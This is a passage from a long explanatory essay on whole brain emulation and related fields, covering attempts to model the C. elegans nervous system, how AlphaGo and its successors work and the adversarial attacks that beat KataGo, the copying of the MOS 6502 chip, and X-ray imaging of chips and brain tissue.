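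Many signals bypass the synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread to distant cells, and about 150 receptors for them. Such chemicals can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. For example, a network of 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters drives two rhythms, one for each of two parts of the stomach. Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others found that in the presence of certain neuromodulators, a neuron that normally takes part in one rhythm can join the other.

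Worms can also learn, for example to associate a temperature with food and later seek out that temperature. Kaufman argues that because they do this without growing new neurons or connections, they must be changing the weights. The models of the time all had fixed weights, so they couldn't learn. Even a correct set of weights would describe only one worm at one time.

### Two neurons, worked through

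A network of just two neurons is enough to show how much the signs matter. A connects to B, and B connects back to A. Both are graded cells that pass on a signal in proportion to their voltage. If a and b are their voltages relative to rest, in arbitrary units, then:

τ da/dt = −a + vb + I

τ db/dt = −b + ua

Here u is the weight of the connection from A to B, v is the weight of the connection back, I is a steady input to A, such as a touch, and τ is the time constant of both neurons. The neurons settle where both rates of change are zero, at a = I/(1 − uv) and b = ua. The table shows the four possible combinations of signs for the weights when the input is 1 and both weights have a size of 0.8.

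| A's effect on B | B's effect on A | A settles at | B settles at | When the input stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | Excites | 2.78 | 2.22 | Activity fades about five times more slowly than in a single cell |
| Inhibits | Inhibits | 2.78 | −2.22 | Activity fades about five times more slowly than in a single cell |
| Excites | Inhibits | 0.61 | 0.49 | Activity fades about as fast as in a single cell |
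| Inhibits | Excites | 0.61 | −0.49 | Activity fades about as fast as in a single cell |

All four networks have the same wiring diagram. If A senses touch and a rise in B's voltage makes the worm reverse, a touched worm backs away when A excites B and stays where it is when A inhibits B. The sizes of the weights also matter. If both connections are excitatory and the weights are 1.1 instead of 0.8, the neurons never settle. Each keeps driving the other's voltage up until the cells reach some physical limit that the equations leave out.

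Recording the neurons helps, but it may not reveal the sign or strength of their connections. Someone who records only A and finds that it settles at 2.78 can't tell whether the two connections both excite or both inhibit. Weights of 0.4 and 1.6 would also fit, because A's level depends only on the product of the two weights. In this tiny network, recording B too would distinguish these possibilities. But in a worm with many unrecorded neurons, one of them may be driving both of the recorded cells, which is why Dalrymple wanted to stimulate neurons as well as film them.

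### Why nobody had finished by 2021

The simplest explanation is that the instruments did not exist. Biologists first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005. Inserting an electrode meant dissecting the worm and holding it still, and the electrode reached only one or a few cells. A moving worm bends and stretches, so software struggled to match each glowing dot to its neuron. OpenWorm's history dates the first technique for viewing all the neurons at once to May 2014, after Nemaload had ended. The lack of instruments fits the record well, since the Hiroshima group, OpenWorm and Busbice all lacked the same measurements and had to invent or borrow them.

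Lack of money is a plausible second cause. OpenWorm's public appeal raised a small fraction of what the map alone had cost, and Nemaload ended partly because it was short of money. But more money would have bought OpenWorm better software, and software wasn't what held it back. The money would have helped more in a laboratory that measured living neurons.

Academic careers were also badly suited to the problem. Kaufman found groups that had tried for a while and moved on. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the lack of a single team recording, stimulating and modelling the same animals. OpenWorm's first overview paper, *OpenWorm* (2014), presents the project's open, volunteer structure as a way around the difficulties of doing such work in universities. The history of the connectome supports this complaint. The map took 15 years, which few laboratories would allow today. According to Emmons,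 the Medical Research Council did not periodically review Brenner's laboratory, and researchers there were under little pressure to publish.

The remaining possibility is that the worm is harder to emulate than its 302 neurons suggest, because each may have to do more than a neuron in a larger brain. Hayworth suspected that a well-studied piece of mammalian tissue, such as the retina, would be easier. Larson disagreed, because biologists knew far more about the worm's cells and genes, and could control the whole animal's inputs and outputs. The attempts up to 2021 can't settle this, because nobody had yet built a model from a full set of measurements and seen it fail. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at modelling a nervous system from its molecules and wiring upwards.

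Missing data therefore looks like the main reason, and money and incentives seem to explain why the data came so late. The new measurements that began to arrive around 2019, and models such as BAAIWorm (2024), are a better test of whether there is a more fundamental obstacle.

### A test for an uploaded worm

Kaufman's 2014 review also proposes a way to tell whether someone has uploaded a worm. Experimenters would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and a second group to respond another way, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responds as its original did, the scans have captured something the worms learned. Kaufman would also want the simulated worms to be able to learn new responses.

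None of the models built by 2021 could have passed this test. They used no data from any trained individual, so a model of a worm from the first group would have been identical to a model of a worm from the second. Even an accurate map has this problem if it combines data from several animals.

The modellers would have to work without knowing which worm had which training. Otherwise they could adjust the weights until the right answer came out, as the Hiroshima group did with its reversing worm. They would also need more than one pair, because guessing would be right half the time for a single pair but only once in 1,024 attempts for ten pairs in a row. A pass would show that the scan had recovered one memory, but the copy might still get the rest of the worm's behaviour wrong.

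## Go-playing programs and deep learning, 2012 to 2020

In 2012 a deep neural network won the leading annual contest for image-recognition programs by a wide margin, and many AI researchers began moving to deep learning. The board game Go soon became the clearest public measure of what deep learning could do. Between 2014 and 2017, while nobody had a working model of the worm, Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating the best professionals. Their developers then removed most of the human knowledge they had built in, and the programs got stronger. People disagree about how much this shows about general intelligence, because Go is unusually well suited to machines.

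### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. Chess programs such as Deep Blue looked ahead through possible sequences of moves and scored the resulting positions, and both steps are much harder in Go.

A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, according to Big Think. Looking four moves ahead means examining 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions in chess and 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, in Go. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, though many break the rules.

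Scoring positions was the worse problem. A chess program gets a useful estimate by adding up the pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns. Go stones are all alike, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may become clear only dozens of moves later. Programs that used hand-written rules to judge this reached a medium amateur level, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026).

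In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, found a way to avoid scoring unfinished positions. His method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays the rest of the game many times with more or less random moves and counts the wins. If Black wins 60 of 100 random games from one position and 40 from another, the first is probably better for Black. The program then spends more time on the moves that win more often. This took Go programs to a strong amateur level.

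In March 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda, but only with a four-stone head start. Levinovitz (2014), in *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win*, asked Coulom when a program would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, suggested that programs might master the game by using randomness, as Coulom's method does.

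Coulom's guess of ten years was reasonable for programs of that type, but the progress came from neural networks, which Plaat recalls most games researchers had considered too slow and inaccurate to be useful. By the end of 2014, a network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had trained on professional games played better than GNU Go, the best-known rule-based program, and had won some games against a Monte Carlo program. In October 2015, about a year and a half after Coulom's forecast, a program beat a professional without a head start.

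### How AlphaGo worked

That program was AlphaGo, from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In their post *AlphaGo*, which accompanied the team's paper in *Nature*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe a tree search guided by two deep networks. The policy network proposes moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 possible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to reach the end of the game.

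According to Plaat, the engineers first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 28 million positions from 160,000 games. After three weeks it predicted the move correctly 57 percent of the time on positions it had not seen. Silver and Hassabis give the previous record as 44 percent. The engineers also trained a much simpler network that was right only 24 percent of the time but ran 1,500 times faster.

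In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the policy network spent a day playing about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. The training program made moves from won games slightly more likely and moves from lost games slightly less likely. The improved network, which chose moves without looking ahead, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program, while a network trained only on human games won 11 percent.

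Finally, the engineers generated 30 million positions from self-play and trained the value network to predict the winner from each. They avoided using many positions from the same game because successive positions differ by only one stone and have the same winner. A network trained on them could memorise the games instead of learning to judge positions.

During a match, AlphaGo ran many thousands of simulations before each move. Each had four steps:

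1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves explored so far, at each point taking the move with the highest score under a selection rule.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it, and use the policy network to give each legal move a probability.
3. Estimate the winner by combining the value network's prediction with the result of one quick game, which the fast network plays to the end.
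4. Add the result to the record of every move along the path.

AlphaGo then played the move that it had tried most often.

The search worked better with the network trained to imitate humans than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Plaat reports that the team guessed this was because the human-trained network produced a wider range of good moves, while the other concentrated on a single move. Self-play therefore contributed to the finished program mainly by producing the positions used to train the value network.

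### The selection rule, worked through

The rule in the first step gives each move a score:

score = w/n + C × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here, n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is how many of those ended in a win, p is the move's probability from the policy network, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. C is a constant that sets how much the program explores, and AlphaGo set it to 5. The first term is high for moves that have done well so far, and the second is high for moves that the policy network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried.

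Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position. It has tried move A 80 times and won 44, and the policy network gives A a probability of 0.6. It has tried move B 20 times and won 10, and B's probability is 0.1. The remaining probability is spread thinly over moves that it has not tried. The scores are:

A: 44/80 + 5 × 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.55 + 0.37 = 0.92

B: 10/20 + 5 × 0.1 × 10/21 = 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74

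The program tries A again. Each try shrinks A's second term, while B's slowly grows because the total number of simulations is rising. If A keeps winning 55 percent of the time, the program tries A 70 more times and then goes back to B. If B had won 14 of its 20 simulations, its score would be 0.94, and the program would try B immediately even though the policy network rated A six times as likely.

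The standard rule in earlier Monte Carlo programs did not include p, and its second term was C × √(ln N / n). Because n is zero for an untried move, the move's score was infinite, so the program had to try every legal move once before trying any move twice. With about 250 moves at every position, these first tries used up most of the search. AlphaGo's rule gives an untried move a finite score in proportion to p, so the program can run thousands of simulations without trying an unlikely move.

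### The matches

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo lost only one of about 500 test games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in London. Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks. Lee Sedol, who held the highest rank and had been perhaps the best player of the previous decade, said before his own match against AlphaGo that he was confident of winning.

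DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators and became famous. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which players still admire. In May 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. These matches are better evidence than a developer's own tests because they were public and the opponents had no stake in DeepMind's success.

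### Taking out the human knowledge

DeepMind followed AlphaGo with three programs, each of which needed less human help than the one before. The table gives DeepMind's own results. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and Atari is a set of 1980s video games.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | Training | Result |
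|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed inputs and quick playouts | 3 days, 4.9 million games; a second run of 40 days | After 3 days, beat the version that played Lee 100–0; after 40, surpassed the one that beat Ke |
| AlphaZero (2017 preprint, 2018 paper) | Features specific to Go | Passed Stockfish after 4 hours, Elmo after 2 and the version that played Lee after 8 | Against Stockfish, 28 wins and 72 draws; against Elmo, 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses; against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero, 60 wins and 40 losses |
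| MuZero (2019 preprint, 2020 paper) | The rules, from the search | About 12 hours for each Atari game | Best results to date on Atari; superhuman at Go, chess and shogi |

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played against itself. As Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, a single network now did the work of the policy and value networks, and its only input was the stones on the board. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move. The share of simulations that went to each option gave a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own because the search had looked ahead. The training program then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

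error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

In the first term, z is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of that result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is 0.64. In the second term, π is the probability of each move from the search and p is the probability from the network. If the search spent 80 percent of its simulations on one move and 20 percent on another, but the network had rated them equally, this term is 0.69. It falls to 0.50 once the network's probabilities match the search's. (A third term, omitted here, discourages large weights.) A better network improves the next search, which then supplies better targets for the network.

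Plaat thinks self-play was faster than learning from human games because the opponent was always exactly as strong as the learner, so the problems got harder gradually. Even after training, the network without search was about 2,000 points weaker on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 100,000.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts specific to Go. For example, a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, so the engineers got eight training examples from every position. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped such tricks and used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. However, the team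 trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so the network's evaluation of positions made up for much less search. The 2017 match put Stockfish at somewhat of a disadvantage by giving it little memory and a fixed minute for every move. For the 2018 paper, DeepMind gave it more memory and a normal tournament clock. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

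The earlier programs used the rules of the game to work out what each imagined move would do to the board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which learns to predict those effects instead. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another predicts how those numbers change after a move and what reward follows, and a third estimates the best moves and the likely result. The numbers don't have to resemble the board as long as the predictions that matter for choosing a move are accurate. But DeepMind still had to connect MuZero to a working copy of each game, which enforced the rules and reported the score.

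The short training times depended heavily on hardware. David Silver, who led the work, told AFP that AlphaGo Zero showed that "algorithms matter much more" than data or computing power, a remark repeated in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. His claim has some support, since AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs and the version that beat Lee needed 48. But AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs, so its four hours of chess training would have taken a single TPU more than two years.

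Other groups have since rebuilt the method from DeepMind's papers, which is good independent evidence that it works. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, a free program by David Wu, overtook ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics processor.

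### What the programs took from neuroscience

The programs drew on neuroscience, but only in very general ways. Researchers first proposed artificial neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s as models of nerve cells. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small pattern detector at every point of the board. That design derives from experiments on the visual system of cats. Reinforcement learning came partly from psychological research on how animals learn from rewards. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has a doctorate in neuroscience.

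The engineers needed no connectome or other measurements of a brain. They chose the number of layers, the size of the pattern detectors and the constant in the selection rule by testing what won games. Some of the design is also quite unlike a brain. A convolutional layer uses the same weights across the whole board, whereas each synapse in a brain has its own strength. The programs also keep exact win counts for thousands of imagined games, which no human player does.

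This weakens Hanson's argument for emulation, that copying a brain doesn't require a theory, because training turned out not to require one either. Nobody at DeepMind could write down what makes a Go position good, but they didn't need to, because the network learned to judge positions from the results of games. Go alone could not show whether the same would be true of intelligence in general.

### How much success at Go showed

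In 2014 Levinovitz wrote that Go matches "help show just how far machines have to go" to reach anything like human intelligence. If losing at Go was evidence that machines were far from human intelligence, then winning had to be at least some evidence that they were closer, though there are good reasons to think it was weak evidence.

The rules of Go determine everything that can happen, both players see the whole board, and the final score is exact. Most importantly, Go takes little compute to simulate. Assuming about 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's three days of training involved some 1.6 trillion simulations. Someone running a company or treating a patient can't try each decision a thousand times first, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was right.

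Silver and colleagues accept a narrower version of this objection, that Go suits their networks unusually well because its rules are the same all over the board, captures depend on neighbouring points, and every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess has long-range moves, special rules for particular squares and many draws, so AlphaZero's results are a good answer to the narrower objection, but not to the broader one, since chess and shogi are also closed, exactly scored and quick to simulate. MuZero goes a little further because it doesn't need to be given the rules, but it still needed enormous amounts of practice. Its main training run used about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play.

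Another doubt was whether AI could handle games with hidden information. In early 2016 Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would struggle for a while to win at poker with a full table, where players can't see one another's cards. In 2019 a program beat top professionals at six-player poker. But it relied mainly on a different algorithm from AlphaGo's, so its success is stronger evidence about AI in general than about how widely AlphaGo's method applies.

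The methods did spread beyond games, which is the best reply to the objection. In 2017 Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with great accuracy in 2020, but it learned from known protein structures and did not use self-play or tree search. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that applied MuZero itself to video compression, where it chose how much data to allocate to each frame. Compressing video well is commercially useful, but like a game, it has a fast simulator (the compression software) and a clear score.

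Deep learning has spread widely, including to language models, while self-play with tree search has worked best on problems that resemble games. AlphaGo was strong evidence that trained networks could acquire a kind of judgement that nobody knew how to program, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in fields where practice is slow and success is hard to define.

Plaat also rates AlphaGo on a scale of machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A "weak" system improves with more data, a "strong" one can also explain what it has learned, and an "ultrastrong" one can teach it to a person. Plaat rates AlphaGo as weak, which seems right, although professionals have learned new openings by studying its games. But Michie's scale measures how well a system can explain itself, and a system that explains itself poorly could still be able to do almost anything.

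### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Even at Go, the programs had weaknesses that nobody noticed for years. Wang and colleagues looked for them in KataGo, by then the strongest program anyone could download. They trained an adversary only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to its weights.

Training the first adversary took about 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory and led KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, the stray stones kept much of its territory from counting. A human referee would probably have given KataGo the game, so the result was partly a quirk of the rules. Wang and colleagues blocked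 this tactic and trained a second adversary.

This adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, which KataGo did not treat as in danger until it was too late. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet the adversary played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. The same trick worked on other leading programs, and strong human players learned to use it without a computer's help.

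Defending against it has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three methods:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022 KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The program stopped losing to the original adversary, but a retrained one still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a very deep search.
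- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing, then won 81 percent of its games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different network.** They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It reached professional strength and lost to the same kind of attack.

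The last result suggests that convolution isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never reach a position that would expose its weaknesses.

These attacks support the sceptics on one point. KataGo evidently had not learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured. It trained on many examples of the ring trick and still failed when the shape changed slightly, whereas an amateur who has heard about the trick once can avoid it. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, though, because Wang and colleagues needed an opponent that would play game after game without learning from its losses to find the trick, and nobody can test a human champion that way.

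## Scanning and copying microchips, 2009 to 2026

A microchip is a good test of the strategy behind whole brain emulation, because engineers know how chips work and can tell whether a copy is right. In 2009 and 2010 a team of three copied a 1970s processor from photographs, without the manufacturer's design files, and the copy ran original games. Two neuroscientists later studied this copy with their field's standard methods but could not work out from the results how the processor computes. So people can copy a machine without understanding it as a whole, which Hanson argued is also true of brains. But the team knew exactly what each part of the chip did, and nobody knows that about the parts of a brain.

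### Copying the 6502

The MOS 6502 processor went on sale in 1975. The Apple I used it, and the Atari 2600 games console and the Commodore 64 used slightly different versions. Its engineers had drawn the layout by hand, so there was no digital design to copy. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the Visual6502 project made one.

The chip measures 4 by 3.5 millimetres, according to Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*. The team dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the surface through a light microscope, stripped off the upper layers and photographed the silicon underneath. They aligned the two sets of photographs and spent about a month in late 2009 outlining the wires and conducting areas. A program then used simple geometric rules to find the transistors and connections. For example,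 a transistor sits wherever a control wire crosses a conducting strip of silicon. The program's output was a netlist, the chip's equivalent of a connectome, which lists every transistor and the wires it touches.

James and colleagues made only 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and caught them all while drawing. But *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that 3,510 transistors came from the photographs and another 1,018 had to be inferred from the rest of the circuit. The inferred transistors pull a wire up to a high voltage when nothing else is holding it low. Chips of this kind need them in predictable places, but someone who knew nothing about chip design would have left them out.

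### Why the wiring was enough

Each traced transistor is a switch with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal, the gate, connects the other two, and a low voltage disconnects them. The simulator treats every wire as either high or low. When an input changes, the program finds each group of wires now joined by closed switches. If the group is connected to ground, all its wires go low. If it is connected to the power supply or one of the inferred transistors instead, they go high. Otherwise, they keep their previous values. The program repeats this until no wire changes value.

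One of the chip's basic circuits, a NAND gate, has two switches in a row between an output wire and ground. An inferred transistor holds the output high unless both switches close. The table compares this circuit with an imaginary one that has the same wiring but whose switches close when their gates are low.

| Input A | Input B | Output with the 6502's switches | Output with the opposite switches |
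|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Low |
| Low | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | High |
| High | High | Low | High |

The imaginary circuit is an OR gate, so its output is high when at least one input is. Nobody could tell the two circuits apart from a wiring diagram alone. This wasn't a problem for the team, because all the transistors they traced on the 6502 close when their gates are high. But it was a problem for the worm's modellers, who knew neither the signs nor the strengths of its connections.

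In 2010 the team also copied the chip that connected the Atari to a television. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, a blog post by the programmer Russ Cox, reports that the two simulated chips together ran Atari games without any debugging. This is much better evidence of an accurate copy than the Hiroshima worm's retreat when poked, because nobody had adjusted the netlist to make the games work.

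The copy is an emulation at the level of switches, by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. The chip has the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation would need, so the simulator can treat each wire as either high or low. Hobbyists have also built a working 6502, *The MOnSter 6502*, from separate transistors on a 12-by-15-inch circuit board, so the processor's function doesn't depend on its size.

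The number of parts was not what held back the worm's modellers. The 6502 has more than ten times as many traced transistors as *C. elegans* has neurons, and three people had a working copy about a year after photographing the chip.

### Neuroscience on a chip

Many neuroscientists believed their main problem was a shortage of data. Jonas and Kording tested this on the copied processor, because they could record every transistor and wire at every moment. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

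They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder turns it into control signals, and an arithmetic unit adds or compares numbers held in small stores called registers. One register, the accumulator, holds the results. Each unit is made of smaller circuits, such as adders, which are made of gates like the one above.

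The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, roughly a thousandth of the chip's real speed, so nobody played the games and the recordings cover them starting up.

Neuroscientists often damage part of an animal's brain to find out which behaviours depend on it. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games failed for 1,560 of the transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. The other 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

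The transistors do small, general jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails without one if it needs that job while starting up. A neuroscientist who found 186 cells like this in a brain might well conclude, wrongly, that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording doubt that the same pattern would hold for other games.

Their other methods gave similar results:

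| Method | What they found | How it compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Group the transistors around three registers by their connections | Several "types", including some that store data and some that invert signals | The roles are real, but there is only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | None of the five examples shown directly controls brightness |
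| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Almost none between most pairs, but strong coordination across the group | Very simple interactions produced a pattern like the one seen in brains |
| Average the activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one area's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
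| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock, and one follows its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

Some of these findings are correct, and the groups of transistors would help someone start to work out the circuit. But nobody could derive the idea of an adder or an instruction decoder from them.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in ways that call for caution. Neurons are analogue, noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and each has thousands of inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording still see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. The chip should have been easier to analyse in several ways, since it has one type of transistor and behaves identically every time.

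The choice of experiments is a more serious limitation. A video game uses almost everything on the chip at once, and a good experimenter would begin with something simpler, such as a program that only adds. Jonas and Kording agree that isolating one operation would have made the damage experiments more informative. They chose not to, partly because neuroscientists can rarely make an animal use just one kind of computation. Their results are therefore good evidence that more data won't make these methods work when the behaviour is complicated, but weak evidence that no experiments could have revealed the design.

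Biologists in other fields have taken up the argument. *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review, suggests that research on gene regulation in single cells similarly has a great deal of data but few satisfying explanations of the mechanism. Jonas and Kording also point to artificial neural networks, which remain hard to explain even though engineers can inspect every weight.

The paper is more encouraging for emulation than for neuroscience. The netlist ran the games whether or not anyone could explain the recordings, and Jonas and Kording stress that they could not have done their study without it. But brain modellers have to estimate synaptic weights partly from recordings. Granger causality attempts something similar, and on the chip it missed a real influence. A connectome helps modellers by showing them which connections to look for, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

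### Photographing modern chips with X-rays

A light microscope was good enough to image the 6502. The wires in a modern chip can be tens of nanometres wide, far narrower than a wavelength of visible light, and they lie in many layers. An electron microscope can resolve them, but engineers have to remove the layers one by one, which destroys the chip. X-rays pass through the whole stack and have a short enough wavelength, but X-ray lenses can't produce images this fine.

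Ptychography replaces the lens with a calculation. It needs very orderly ("coherent") X-rays, which come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. Researchers aim a beam a few micrometres wide at one spot on the sample, and a detector several metres behind the sample records the pattern of scattered X-rays, called a diffraction pattern. They then move the sample by less than the beam's width, so that the next spot overlaps the last, and record another pattern.

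The detector measures the brightness of the X-rays at each point but not their phase, the stage each wave has reached in its cycle. The image can't be calculated directly without the phase, so a computer starts with a guess and calculates the diffraction pattern each spot should produce. It replaces the calculated brightness with the measured brightness, keeps the calculated phase, and works backwards to a better guess. Because the spots overlap, a wrong guess that fits one pattern will usually conflict with the next. After a few hundred rounds, the image stops changing much. Images from hundreds of angles are then combined into a three-dimensional volume, as in a hospital CT scan.

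Mirko Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged microchips in three dimensions at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres (*High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, 2017). One sample came from an Intel processor whose design they did not have. The sample was about 10 micrometres in diameter, and its narrowest wires were about 45 nanometres wide (Robinson, *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*, 2017). The team had to mill it out of the chip, so only the scan itself was non-destructive.

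In 2019 Holler's group removed that step by tilting the axis on which the sample turns, which let them scan a flat chip whole. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes a coarse scan of an area 300 micrometres square, which the group used to choose a smaller region for a detailed scan. The detailed scan took two days and covered a disc 40 micrometres across and 4 micrometres thick at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

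Tomas Aidukas and colleagues, at the same institute, reached 4 nanometres in 2024 on a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. They split each long exposure into a burst of short ones, which reduced the blur from small movements. An improved algorithm also helped, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. The team recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second, each a cube 4 nanometres wide. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso in *Physics Today*. At that rate, the scan would have covered about 130 cubic micrometres, a cube about 5 micrometres wide.

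These scans were mainly for finding faults and comparing finished chips with their designs. None covered enough of a processor to make a running copy.

### The same method on brain tissue

Brain tissue is much harder to scan. Copper wires stand out from the material around them, but proteins and fats scatter X-rays only slightly differently from water. Researchers can add heavy metals to increase the contrast, but the metals absorb X-rays, which makes the tissue and the resin around it deform or disintegrate.

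A sharper image also needs a far larger dose of radiation. Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues (2025) write in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* that the dose rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution, so five times finer detail takes 5⁴, or 625, times the dose. To deal with the radiation damage, they embedded the tissue in an epoxy resin developed for the nuclear and aerospace industries, cooled it to about −178 °C, and used software to estimate and correct for the sample's deformation during the scan. Standard resins began to lose material above about 6 × 10⁸ gray (the unit of absorbed dose), while this one survived more than 1.15 × 10¹⁰ gray.

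The best image had a resolution of 38 nanometres, in a piece of mouse brain about 10 by 10 by 5 micrometres. To test how well people could recognise synapses, Bosch and colleagues used an electron microscope to re-image a larger sample that had been scanned at a lower dose. Three experts looked at 240 randomly chosen cubes, each a micrometre wide. In the X-ray images they recognised 65 percent of the cubes that contained a synapse, and 80 percent of the cubes they picked out did contain one. Results tended to be better with the sharper scan, but that test used only 29 cubes.

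The Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* goes further, saying that the researchers could "reliably identify" synapses and quoting one of them as saying that the result matches the best electron microscopy. The measurements don't support that yet. The test used electron microscope images as the correct answers, and tracing software made split and merge errors on the thinner fibres in the X-ray images. X-ray imaging is still some way from the 10 to 20 nanometre voxel size that Schons gives as necessary.

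Improving resolution from 38 to 20 nanometres takes about 13 times the dose under the fourth-power rule. The sharpest scan used roughly 2.5 × 10⁹ gray, so a 20-nanometre scan would need about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ gray, nearly three times what the resin has withstood in tests. Bosch and colleagues are more optimistic, citing theoretical estimates that the tested tolerance is enough to scan a whole mouse brain at better than 20 nanometres. Higher contrast would also reduce the dose needed. Researchers in London have increased contrast two to four times by drying stained tissue so that air replaces the material between its structures.

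### How long a chip or a piece of cortex would take

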